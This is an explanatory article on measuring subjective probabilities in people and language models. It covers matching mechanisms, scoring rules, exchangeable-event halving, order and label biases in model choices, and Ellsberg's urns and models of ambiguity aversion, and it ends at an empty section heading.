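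*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents the mechanism as a list of choices. To elicit a probability, the first row offers a choice between \$20 if the event occurs and a 1% chance of \$20. The lottery's chance rises by one percentage point in each row, up to 100%. The participant names the row where they would switch from the bet to the lottery. The experimenter fills in all 100 choices from that answer, picks one row at random and pays out whatever the participant chose there. If the participant names a false switch point, they get the option they like less in some rows and a better one in none. According to Healy, David Grether first proposed the procedure for beliefs in 1981 and Edi Karni studied it formally in 2009, though the idea comes directly from Savage.

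Karni's version replaces the list with a random number $z$ between 0 and 1. The participant reports a probability $r$. If $z$ is below $r$, they get the bet on the event; otherwise they get a lottery that wins with chance $z$. For someone who believes the event has probability $p$, the overall chance of winning is

$$rp + \int_r^1 z\,dz = rp + \frac{1-r^2}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $p - r$, so the best report is $r = p$. A different report lowers the chance of winning by $(r-p)^2/2$. Someone who believes 60% and reports 50% loses only half a percentage point of that chance, or \$5 in expected winnings on a \$1,000 prize. The incentive to report the last few percentage points accurately is therefore weak, even with real money.

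Karni's mechanism works with any attitude to risk, as long as the participant has a probability for the event and prefers a higher chance of the better prize. Healy's argument for honest reporting assumes only monotonicity, his term for never preferring a payment scheme that is worse on some rows and better on none. The experimenter must also be able to find out whether the event happened before paying, which rules out many of the questions people ask language models.

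Ambiguity aversion can undermine monotonicity. An agent might prefer a 45% lottery both to a bet on an event and to a bet against it. If the experimenter asks both questions and pays for one at random, the agent can take both bets and have a 50% chance of winning whether or not the event happens, because exactly one of the bets wins. That is better than the 45% lottery, so the agent has a reason to accept bets it would refuse on their own. Healy warns that the mechanism isn't trustworthy for ambiguity-averse people who reason about the random selection in this way. With a language model, the experimenter can ask each question in a separate conversation without mentioning the others.

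Separate questions may help people too. Healy cites an experiment he ran with Alexander Brown in which participants answered untruthfully when they saw the whole list on one screen, but truthfully when each row had its own screen and the order was random.

### Scoring rules

Another approach scores the reported probability $r$ against the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual probability $p$ gives the highest expected score. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a score of $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. The expected score changes with $r$ at a rate of $2(p-r)$, so it is highest at $r = p$.

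This guarantee applies to expected points, so risk aversion matters again. An agent with square-root utility that believes an event is 80% likely does best by reporting about 74%, which narrows the difference between its two possible payoffs. To prevent this, the experimenter can pay the score as a chance of winning a fixed prize. Under this binarized rule, a report of 80% earns a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. The agent then maximizes its chance of winning, so its utility for money doesn't affect its best report, as in matching.

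Pęski and Stewart (2026) explain in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* that scoring can also distort the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Suppose a model gets one point for answering a multiple-choice question correctly and up to two more from the quadratic rule for its stated confidence. It thinks its best answer is 40% likely to be right, but it knows that another answer is wrong. If it chooses its best answer and reports its confidence honestly, it earns $0.4 + 2 \times 0.76 = 1.92$ points on average. If it chooses the answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence, it gets 2 points for certain. Karni's mechanism doesn't reward deliberately choosing a wrong answer on such a question, because its expected payoff rises with the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

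A payment rule can be sound in theory and still confuse participants. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) in which people reported more accurate beliefs when told that honesty would maximize their expected payment than when the instructions spelled out the binarized rule's payments.

### When no payment reaches the model

Economists call a mechanism "incentive compatible" if honest reporting gives participants the outcome they prefer. It is doubtful that the term applies to a language model in an ordinary experiment, because the model receives neither the \$20 nor the lottery. If the prompt describes a payment, the model may maximize the imaginary winnings, or it may recognize a textbook problem and give the number that textbooks recommend.

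Models also do not always find the best report when one exists. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), four models bid an average of 2.67 below an item's value to them in auctions where beliefs about the other bidders should not affect the best bid. When the prompt encouraged them to think about what their opponents believed, this average grew to 3.47.

Choices between a bet and a lottery also involve imaginary money, but the model only has to choose as if winning were better than not winning, which is easier than working out an optimal report. Experimenters can test whether it does this by having it choose between a 40% and a 50% chance of the same prize. A model that doesn't reliably take the 50% chance has no meaningful matching probability.

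### ChatGPT and the two urns

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave Karni's mechanism to three versions of ChatGPT, copying an experiment on people by Charles Holt and Angela Smith. One urn contained two light balls and one dark ball, and the other contained one light and two dark. The roll of a die determined which urn the experimenter drew from. After seeing up to four draws, with each ball going back before the next draw, participants reported the probability that the balls came from the first urn. If the urns were equally likely and the only ball drawn was dark, the correct answer is

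$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3}} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The prompt offered a \$6 fee for showing up and a possible \$1,000 prize, paid privately in cash. It then explained the payment rule and included an instruction to give the report that maximized the chance of winning.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
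| Variation in reports explained by the correct probability | 0.7% | 41.8% | 88.0% | 63.5% |
| Efficiency of the implied choice of urn | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |

Efficiency compares the chance of naming the right urn by always choosing the one the report favours with the best achievable chance. GPT-4's reports were much less accurate than people's, but its efficiency was almost as high, because a report of 70% leads to the same choice as one of 95%. GPT-3.5's reports were almost unrelated to the correct answers, and one gave an impossible probability of 2.

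These results show that the models rapidly got better at calculating a probability from stated chances, but we can learn little from them about whether the payment rule made the reports more honest. Mu and colleagues say it is unclear what incentive a model would have to misreport, and they kept the mechanism to stay close to the human experiment. The promise of money may not have mattered much to people either. Mu and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose between two bingo cages. Participants with a chance of payment had an efficiency of 93.5%, against 92.3% for those without, and the difference was not significant.

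A number reported under Karni's mechanism is also similar in kind to an ordinary stated probability, since the model still writes down a number after reading that accuracy is rewarded. Separate choices between a bet and a lottery are a more independent check, because the model never has to state a probability.

### What models take "likely" to mean

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used such choices to find out how models interpret phrases about probability. One option gave a numerical chance of winning \$100, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, and the other used a phrase, such as "likely to win \$100". They tested 14 phrases on seven models and sampled each choice 256 times.

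To find the matching probability, they drew a straight line between the offers on either side of an even split. Applied to the invented kidney results, their method uses the 18 lottery choices at 43.75% and the 27 at 50%, and gives

$$43.75 + \frac{20-18}{27-18} \times 6.25 \approx 45.1\%,$$

almost the same as the logistic curve. The next table shows some of their results for four of the models, alongside the figures for people that they took from earlier research.

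| Phrase | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 88% | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |
| very likely | 90% | 58% | 83% | 68% | 52% |
| likely | 80% | 42% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| possible | 60% | 36% | 55% | under 5% | under 5% |
| uncertain | 50% | 35% | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |
| unlikely | 25% | 33% | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |

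Wang and colleagues report exact values where the table gives "under 5%" or "over 95%", and many of these are close to 2.5% or 97.5%. The exact values appear to come from extending the line beyond the lowest or highest chance offered, so it is safer to conclude only that the probability is below 5% or above 95%.

The results were broadly consistent with human judgement for "almost certain", but all seven models were below the human figure for "very likely", "likely", "somewhat likely", "possible" and "uncertain". GPT-5-mini took a 5% chance of \$100 more often than a "possible" \$100. The models also didn't always order the phrases sensibly, and Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, had a matching probability under 5% for "likely" and about 20% for "unlikely". Wang and colleagues still consider the results as a whole broadly consistent with human judgement.

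The figures may be low because GPT-5-mini interprets "possible" as a very small chance, which is a reasonable reading in a lottery advertisement, or because it avoids options that don't state a chance. The prompt template also always puts the lottery first and labels it K, so a preference for that position or letter would lower every matching probability. Most of the models had to answer without reasoning, and the two commercial ones could reason but not calculate expected values. Wang and colleagues didn't offer the lotteries to people, so it isn't clear how many people would also take a small known chance over a "possible" win.

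An earlier set of phrases exposed a more basic problem, which is that a phrase may have no single matching probability. When Qwen2.5 7B chose between "It's undoubtedly to win \$100" and a lottery, it switched back and forth as the lottery's stated chance of winning rose, so there were several points of indifference. Bisection would have found one of them without revealing the others, so it is better to sample the whole range of offers before trusting a search.

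If a model treats a phrase and a percentage as equivalent, exchanging them shouldn't affect its other choices. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing percentages with phrases in a different set of gambles and fitting prospect theory, a model of human choice that allows for distorted probabilities and a stronger response to losses than to gains. When phrases described the riskier option, the estimated weight that Qwen2.5 32B gave to losses relative to gains rose from 1.2 to 2.0. However, the phrases were often poor matches for the percentages they replaced. For this model, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but their matching probabilities were 46% and 97.5%, or 32% and 68% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The change in the model's choices therefore doesn't show that matching itself failed.

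Researchers can also ask models directly what the phrases mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has models give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven phrases. Using both methods on the same models would show whether a model uses its stated meaning of "likely" when it chooses.

### Preferences that matching cannot remove

Matching assumes that the agent cares only about the prize and its chance of winning. People sometimes also care what they are betting on. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) found that matching led people to overstate their beliefs about themselves by 18%, because they preferred bets that involved their own ability to equivalent random bets. A model could have a similar preference, or the opposite one, when it bets on whether its own answer is correct.

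Ambiguity aversion affects a much wider range of questions, because a bet on an event usually comes without a stated chance. In the invented kidney example, a model could believe its stated 60% probability of disease but, because of ambiguity aversion, treat the bet as equal to a lottery with a 45% chance of winning. A model that believes 45% and has no ambiguity aversion would make the same choice in every comparison between this bet and a lottery, so changing the prize or adding more values of $q$ wouldn't distinguish the two models.

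## Finding equally likely events by swapping prizes

An experimenter can offer a choice between two bets with unstated chances instead of matching a bet with a lottery. Suppose a model must choose between a bet that pays \$100 if the temperature in Rotterdam at 2 pm on a coming January day is below 4°C and one that pays \$100 if it is 4°C or higher. If the model has no preference between the bets, and ambiguity aversion lowers the appeal of both by the same amount, it presumably assigns the two events equal probability.

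Chew and Sagi (2006), in *Event Exchangeability*, built a theory of probability on this kind of indifference. They call two events that can't both happen exchangeable if the agent never minds swapping their prizes. For events $E$ and $E'$, this means that

$$(x \text{ if } E,\; x' \text{ if } E',\; f \text{ otherwise}) \;\sim\; (x' \text{ if } E,\; x \text{ if } E',\; f \text{ otherwise})$$

for all prizes $x$ and $x'$ and for every arrangement $f$ of prizes in the remaining states, where $\sim$ stands for indifference. Ramsey's coin, with one prize on heads and another on tails, is the special case in which the two events cover every possibility.

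Chew and Sagi define exchangeable events by an agent's preferences, but statisticians use the word for a property of a probability distribution, an idea that also goes back to de Finetti. They call a sequence of observations exchangeable if reordering the observations doesn't change its probability, and *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) uses the word in this sense. If a coin has an unknown bias, for example, two heads followed by a tail are as likely as a tail followed by two heads. Heads may still be far more likely than tails, in which case an agent would care a great deal about swapping the prizes on heads and tails.

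### From indifference to probability

Exchangeable events sound equally likely, but Chew and Sagi give an example in which that reading fails. An agent receives $x$ if $A$ happens, $y_1$ if $B_1$ happens, $y_2$ if $B_2$ happens and $z$ if $C$ happens, and values the package at

$$V = x + z + \frac{y_1+y_2}{2} + \frac{(y_1-y_2)\,x}{4}.$$

When $B_1$ and $B_2$ pay the same amount $y$, this reduces to $x + y + z$. The agent therefore doesn't mind swapping prizes between the combined event "$B_1$ or $B_2$" and either $A$ or $C$. Now let $B_1$ pay 1 and $B_2$ pay nothing. A prize of 1 on $A$ gives a total value of 1.75, but moving it to $C$ gives 1.5. So $A$ and $C$ aren't exchangeable with each other, even though each is exchangeable with the combined event.

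Chew and Sagi rule out such cases with three conditions. First, if two events are exchangeable and one is enlarged by adding a further possibility, the enlarged event can't be exchangeable with the other event or any part of it. Second, of any two events that can't both happen, one must contain a part that is exchangeable with the other. Third, there can't be an infinite sequence of events, no two of which can happen together, where each is exchangeable with the next, unless the agent treats them all as impossible. Chew and Sagi prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a unique probability distribution that gives exchangeable events the same probability and captures everything the agent cares about besides the prizes.

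The agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility for this to work. For instance, it could rank gambles by average payoff and break ties by choosing the gamble with less variance. That agent violates one of Savage's postulates but satisfies all three of Chew and Sagi's conditions.

The second condition is hard to meet when the events involve different kinds of uncertainty. Someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in each of two urns, yet still prefer to bet on the urn whose contents are known. No single probability distribution describes those preferences. In an earlier draft, Chew and Sagi (2004) therefore also applied exchangeability within "small worlds", or limited groups of events. A similar idea is the source, a group of events whose uncertainty comes from the same mechanism, such as one urn or one city's temperature. *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*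 (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for analysing uncertainty based on the distinction between sources.

### Halving a range of temperatures

If a source produces a number, an experimenter can adjust two events until they become exchangeable. In the Rotterdam example, the model chooses between a bet on "below $z$" and a bet on "$z$ or above", with the same prize on each. It should always take the second bet at $z = -50$°C and the first at $z = 50$°C. At some temperature in between, the two bets are equally attractive. Exactly one of the two events must happen, so each should have a probability of 50%, and this temperature is the revealed median.

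Suppose the first split falls at 4°C. The experimenter then splits the lower half by finding the $z$ at which the model is indifferent between "below $z$" and "between $z$ and 4°C", and splits the upper half the same way. If these splits fall at 1.5°C and 6.5°C, the three points divide the range into four intervals that the model's choices treat as equally likely. Halving each interval again would give eighths.

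In separate conversations, the experimenter asks for the probability of a temperature below each of these points. With invented answers, the comparison might look like this:

| Temperature | Revealed probability of a lower temperature | Stated probability of a lower temperature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 25% | 12% | 13 points |
| 4°C | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 6.5°C | 75% | 66% | 9 points |

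The model's bets imply colder weather than its stated forecast. The stated probabilities fit a normal distribution with a mean of 5.2°C and a standard deviation of 3.1°C, so the gap of 15 percentage points at the median corresponds to only 1.2°C. The same 1.2°C would produce a smaller gap in percentage points if the forecast were more spread out, so the difference is worth reporting in both percentage points and degrees.

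### Why ambiguity aversion cancels within a source

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, explain the cancellation with a model that covers many theories of choice. A bet that pays $x$ if $E$ happens and nothing otherwise has the value

$$f(P(E))\,U(x),$$

where $P$ is the agent's probability, $U$ is its utility with $U(0)=0$, and $f$ is an increasing function that includes the effect of ambiguity aversion. Indifference between the two temperature bets means that

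$$f(P(\text{below } z))\,U(100) = f(P(z \text{ or above}))\,U(100).$$

The utility of \$100 cancels. Because $f$ is increasing, it can give the same value to both events only if their probabilities are equal. The experimenter doesn't need to measure $U$ or $f$.

Suppose an agent reduces any unstated probability short of certainty by a quarter, like the one that valued a 60% chance of kidney disease as a 45% lottery. If it gives each side of 4°C a probability of 50%, it values both temperature bets like a 37.5% lottery. Matching would therefore yield a probability of 37.5% for each side, for a total of only 75%. Halving yields the right median because the agent discounts both bets equally.

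The cancellation fails if the two bets have different functions $f$. Suppose the agent knows Rotterdam well and multiplies probabilities there by 0.9, but multiplies probabilities in New York by 0.75. It would be indifferent between a Rotterdam event it considers 50% likely and a New York event it considers 60% likely, since both products are 0.45. Matching has the same weakness because it always compares two sources, one of which is the lottery.

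The method still assumes that one $f$ applies throughout a source. In their 2011 paper on sources, Abdellaoui and colleagues tested whether people's bets within a source fit a single probability distribution, and could not reject that they did. None of the work described here provides comparable evidence for language models.

Like matching, swapping gives the wrong probability if the value of a prize depends on the event. If points were worth twice as much to a model when the temperature was below $z$, it would be indifferent to the swap when $2p = 1-p$, where $p$ is its probability that the temperature will be below $z$. The experimenter would then record 50% for an event the model considered one third likely.

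### Eighty-two students and two cities

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried their version of the method in December 2012 on 82 students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam. The students bet on the temperatures in Rotterdam and New York at 2 pm on 15 January 2013. Each list of choices moved $z$ through nine values, and the computer allowed only one switch from one bet to the other. At the end, each student played one of their 364 choices for real money. These are the average temperatures at which they were indifferent:

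| Bets | Prize | Rotterdam | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $z$, or above it | €50 | 2.60°C | 0.23°C |
| The same question again | €50 | 3.05°C | −0.02°C |
| The same question with a smaller prize | €10 | 2.57°C | −0.21°C |
| Below $z$, or between $z$ and 0°C | €50 | −3.65°C | −5.00°C |
| Between 0°C and $z$, or above $z$ | €50 | 4.91°C | 4.73°C |

Changing the prize barely moved the median, as the theory requires. The resulting temperature distributions were close to 50 years of records, though slightly too cold for Rotterdam, perhaps because the city had just had several cold winters. For 45 of the 82 students, a model in which $f$ could distort probabilities fitted significantly better than expected utility, so a method that cancels the distortion was useful for many of them.

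The last two questions split the ranges below and above 0°C instead of those below and above each student's own median. This avoids a problem with ordinary halving, where every split depends on the one before it. Suppose an error puts the median at a temperature that the outcome actually has a 55% chance of falling below. Splitting both halves perfectly would then give points at 27.5% and 77.5% instead of 25% and 75%. All three points would be too high, so a single mistake can look like a consistent expectation of warmer weather.

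Each later split adds its own error. If each split is typically off by 5 percentage points of the range it divides, and these errors are independent, the probability labelled 50% is typically wrong by a tenth of its value and the one labelled 12.5% by about a sixth. The total error is larger when the splits are all off in the same direction. If three successive splits each leave 55% of the range on the lower side, the resulting event has a probability of $0.55^3 = 16.6\%$, but the experimenter would record it as 12.5%.

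Splitting at a fixed temperature breaks the chain. If a student gives temperatures below 0°C a probability $p$, the lower split point has $p/2$ below it and the upper one has $p + (1-p)/2$. The difference is

$$\frac{1+p}{2} - \frac{p}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

so half of the probability lies between the two points whatever $p$ is. Abdellaoui and colleagues combined this range with the median to estimate each student's whole distribution from three answers.

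They also found that the typical student's errors were about a third as large in these questions as in choices between a temperature bet and a sure amount of money. This is encouraging for comparisons between similar bets, but they didn't test lotteries with stated chances, which matching uses.

### Equal probabilities that may not add up

If two complementary events are exchangeable, then $P(E) = P(\text{not } E)$. Concluding that both are 50% also requires assuming additivity, meaning that the two probabilities add to one. An agent that gave each event a weight of 0.4, or each a weight of 0.6, would still be indifferent to swapping the prizes.

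Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, reports an experiment in which the method avoided source dependence, a preference for betting on some events because of what one knows about the mechanism behind them. Comparing events from the same source can remove this preference. However, the experiment also found that people's answers might violate additivity, meaning that the probabilities of an event's parts might not add up to the probability of the whole event.

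This is a serious concern for language models because the probabilities they state in separate conversations often fail to add up, and their choices may have the same fault. A model might give each half of the temperature range a weight of 0.5, but give each quarter 0.3 when the prompt describes it on its own. Halving would still locate the quarters, since the weights on either side of each split are equal, and the experimenter would wrongly record 25% for each quarter.

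Combining ranges can reveal some of these violations. The students' average answers for Rotterdam imply that a temperature between −3.65°C and 4.91°C is as likely as one outside that range. Chew and Sagi show that this follows from the definition of exchangeable events, because each outer range is exchangeable with the inner range next to it. An experimenter can test this by offering bets on the two combined events with the same prize. An agent that overweights events described in several parts would prefer "below −3.65°C or above 4.91°C" and fail. An agent that gives both combined events a weight of 0.6 would pass, although these weights add up to 1.2, so passing doesn't prove that additivity holds.

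### First options and favourite labels

Halving looks for the point where an agent is indifferent, and at that point a language model's choice may depend on the order of the options. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, six models played a game in which each player chose one of two actions, and one of the players earned more if the choices matched. The models reasoned before choosing as that player. When neither action had an advantage, Gemma 4 31B took the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each took it in 348 to 355 of 360. When the prize for matching on one action was four times as large, all six models chose that action in at least 95% of replies, so the order of the options mattered mainly when neither action was better.

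In a temperature bet, a habit of favoring the first option can look like a failure of exchangeability. Suppose a model's median is 4°C, but it takes the first bet unless the second is more than 10 percentage points more likely to win. When the bets are "below 4°C" and "above 4°C", it always chooses "below" if that bet comes first. An experimenter who never reverses the order would conclude that the model considers colder weather more likely.

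The search would then settle on the wrong temperature. The model switches to "below" at a probability of 45% when that option comes first and 55% when it comes second. If its beliefs follow a normal curve through the three split points above, those probabilities correspond to about 3.5°C and 4.5°C. The stated forecast gives a 29% chance of a temperature below 3.5°C and 41% below 4.5°C. The experimenter would therefore report a gap of 21 points or 9 points depending only on the order, when the correct gap is 15.

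Using each order equally often helps, but pooling the answers hides the effect of order. At any temperature between 3.5°C and 4.5°C, this model takes "below" in exactly half of the conversations, so bisection could stop anywhere in that range. Finding the switch point separately for each order and taking the midpoint of the two is better.

Labels can also affect choices. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning in the same game, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. The game's prompts therefore used three pairs of letters, with both ways of assigning each pair to the actions and both listing orders, making 12 versions.

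Words with a meaning are harder to balance. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) gave open models unfinished descriptions of dice rolls, coin flips and random choices, and compared their next-token probabilities with the correct chances. Llama 3 70B strongly favoured "Left" over "Right" when the text described them as equally likely, and listing "Right" first didn't produce an equally strong preference for "Right". A model could also favour "below" or "above", and an experimenter can't simply swap those words because they define the events. One solution is to reverse the scale, for example by asking how many degrees the temperature falls short of 20°C, so that "below 4°C" becomes "more than 16 degrees".

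Mondal and colleagues also found that the models tended to favour the first face of a die and, more strongly, the first of several abstract options, although the larger models usually gave the correct probability when asked. Mentioning an earlier roll increased the errors, even when the text said that it did not affect the next one. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the largest error on any face of a single die averaged 11 percentage points without an earlier roll and 25 with one. This is another reason to put each offer in a fresh conversation.

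Their 2024 paper calls these token probabilities the model's "Revealed Belief", but completing a text isn't a choice between bets. A model that continues "The die lands on face" with "1" 30% of the time might still be indifferent between \$100 on face 1 and \$100 on face 2. The published version, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2026), uses the more cautious term "implicit probabilistic reasoning". The models tested date from May 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these biases are weak evidence about current systems. However, the matching-pennies results show that much newer models still have a preference for the first option.

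### A protocol for language models

None of the language-model studies described so far uses the halving method. A study could adapt the students' experiment as follows:

1. Choose one city and a future date and hour, and give the model no access to weather forecasts. Check that it prefers \$100 if the temperature is below 8°C to \$100 if it is below 4°C, since the first bet wins whenever the second does.
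2. Offer "below $z$" against "$z$ or above" at nine temperatures, each time in a fresh conversation. Cross both listing orders with both assignments of two letters and with the normal and reversed scales. Five conversations for each of these eight versions make 360 in total.
3. Fit a curve to the choices for each listing order, and use the midpoint of the two switch points as the median.
4. Split the ranges above and below a fixed temperature in the same way. Together with the median, this takes 1,080 conversations.
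5. Repeat the median question with a different prize. Then offer a bet on the range between the two outer split points against a bet on everything outside it.
6. In other conversations, ask for the probability of a temperature below the revealed median, the probability of one at or above it, and the probability of the range between the outer split points. If the model's statements match its choices, all three should average about 50%.
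7. Repeat everything for a second city, without ever asking the model to choose between bets on different cities.

The precision of the median limits how small a gap the study can detect. In the invented forecast, each degree near the centre covers about 13 percentage points of probability, so an uncertainty of half a degree in the median makes the gap uncertain by about 6 points. The study should also run the choices with and without reasoning, because a model that reasons may write out a forecast and use it to compare the two bets, which would make its choices agree with the forecast by calculation.

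This method is harder to apply to yes-or-no questions. If a model believes that a patient has a 60% chance of kidney disease, "disease" and "no disease" aren't exchangeable, and there is no threshold to adjust until they are. A measurement that determines the diagnosis can supply one. Suppose the patient counts as ill if a lab reading is below 60, and the model's bets imply a median reading of 55 and an upper quartile of 63. Its revealed probability of disease is then between 50% and 75%, which is consistent with a stated 60%. Splitting the range from 55 to 63 into two equally likely parts would narrow that interval.

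## Ellsberg's urns and aversion to unknown probabilities

People can call two events equally likely and still clearly prefer to bet on one of them. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people bet this way when they don't know the probabilities. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. A preference for bets with known probabilities counts as ambiguity aversion only if no single assignment of probabilities can explain it. Ellsberg's two urns are still the standard test for it.

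### One urn with three colours

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. The experimenter draws one ball, and the participant chooses one bet from each pair:

| Pair | Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | \$100 | \$0 | \$0 |
| 1 | Black | \$0 | \$100 | \$0 |
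| 2 | Red or yellow | \$100 | \$0 | \$100 |
| 2 | Black or yellow | \$0 | \$100 | \$100 |

Many people choose "red" from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. Suppose someone who does this maximizes expected utility with a probability $p$ for each colour. Both bets in a pair offer the same prizes, so utility cancels, as in matching. Choosing red over black therefore means that

$$p(\text{red}) > p(\text{black}).$$

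In the same way, choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means that

$$p(\text{black}) + p(\text{yellow}) > p(\text{red}) + p(\text{yellow}).$$

Subtracting $p(\text{yellow})$ from both sides leaves

$$p(\text{black}) > p(\text{red}),$$

which contradicts the first result.

Utility cancels, so neither risk aversion nor the kind of probability weighting that cancels in matching can explain the choices. Both bets in a pair pay the same amount on yellow, and only that amount differs between the two pairs, so the choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Each time, the person picks the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". The chance for black could be anything from zero to two thirds.

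### Two urns with two colours

Ellsberg's other design has one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Futility Closet's *The Ellsberg Paradox* (2016) describes the usual pattern, in which people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn but prefer the known urn for both colours. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has a probability below 50% in the unknown urn, and the same reasoning applies to black. The two probabilities would then add to less than one, although every ball is red or black.

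Within the unknown urn, red and black are exchangeable, because the person doesn't mind swapping the prizes on the two colors. The halving method would therefore assign each color 50%, which is also what the person would probably say if asked. Red from the known urn is 50% likely too, but the person would object to moving a \$100 prize from red in the known urn to red in the unknown urn.

Exchangeability applies only to events that can't both happen, and both urns could produce a red ball. But if the experimenter draws from both urns, a bet on red from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn pay the same when the colours match. They pay differently only when the known urn produces red and the unknown urn black, or the reverse. These two events can't both happen, and the person would rather bet on the first, so they aren't exchangeable.

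In the original design, someone who gives each colour in the unknown urn a 50% chance has no reason to avoid the known urn, so choosing it once doesn't show ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, fixed this by putting 49 white and 51 red balls in the known urn and green and yellow balls in the other. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow. At least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50% or more, which makes it a better bet than white at 49%, so a single choice of white contradicts expected utility. In 39 earlier experiments that Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets surveyed, slightly more than half of participants on average were ambiguity-averse.

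### Four models of the pattern

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's worst-case model, from 1989, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent works out the expected utility of a bet under every distribution in the set and judges the bet by the lowest. In the three-colour urn, suppose the agent considers any probability of black from 0.20 to 0.467, which corresponds to between 18 and 42 black balls. The probability of yellow is two thirds minus that of black, so it has the same range. With a utility of 1 for \$100 and 0 for nothing, the expected utility of a bet is its chance of winning:

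| Bet | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Black | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Red or yellow | 0.533 | 0.800 |
| Black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The agent has both of Ellsberg's preferences. It prefers red to black because 0.333 is more than 0.200, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because 0.667 is more than 0.533. It evaluates black as if there were 18 black balls and "red or yellow" as if there were 42 black balls, so no single distribution can reproduce its choices. Any range for the probability of black that extends to both sides of one third gives the same result. If the lowest probability of black were 0.35, the agent would prefer black to red and would no longer have both preferences.

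The weighted-average model, which Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci published in 2004, also takes account of the best case. It values a bet at

$$\alpha \times (\text{lowest expected utility}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{highest expected utility}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ and the same range, black is worth $0.75 \times 0.200 + 0.25 \times 0.467 = 0.267$ and "red or yellow" is worth 0.600. Both are still worth less than the alternatives with known chances. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent values black at one third, and the preference for red disappears. This model is close to Ellsberg's description, in which people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they don't expect it.

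*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar urn-like problem to show that the range and the weight can't both be recovered from choices. Suppose an agent considers every mixture possible, from no black balls to 60, and uses $\alpha = 0.7$. It values black at $0.3 \times 0.667 = 0.200$ and "red or yellow" at $0.7 \times 0.333 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.533$. The worst-case agent reached the same values with its narrower range. The two agents therefore make the same bets, although one thinks there could be no black balls and the other rules out fewer than 18.

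Schmeidler's Choquet model, also from 1989, gives each event a weight, and the weights don't have to add up like probabilities. Black and yellow could each have a weight of 0.200, while "black or yellow" has a weight of 0.667. For a bet with several payoffs, the agent ranks the payoffs from highest to lowest and multiplies each by the extra weight its event adds. Suppose a bet pays \$100 on black, \$50 on red and nothing on yellow, and "black or red" has a weight of 0.533. With linear utility, the bet is worth $100 \times 0.200 + 50 \times (0.533 - 0.200) = \$36.67$. The worst-case agent would give it the same value, and the two models often agree.

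The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, keeps probabilities but uses them on two levels. The agent assigns a probability to each possible mixture, calculates the expected utility of the bet for each one, applies a function $\varphi$ to the results and then averages them. Suppose it considers 18 and 42 black balls equally likely and $\varphi$ is the square root. The value of a bet on black is then

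$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.200} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.467} = 0.565,$$

compared with $\sqrt{0.333} = 0.577$ for red. "Red or yellow" is worth 0.812 and "black or yellow" 0.816, so this agent also has both preferences, though only just. It treats black like a lottery with a 31.9% chance of winning. Its average probability of black is exactly one third, and it could honestly state that number while betting as if black were less likely than red.

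### Error, caution or preference

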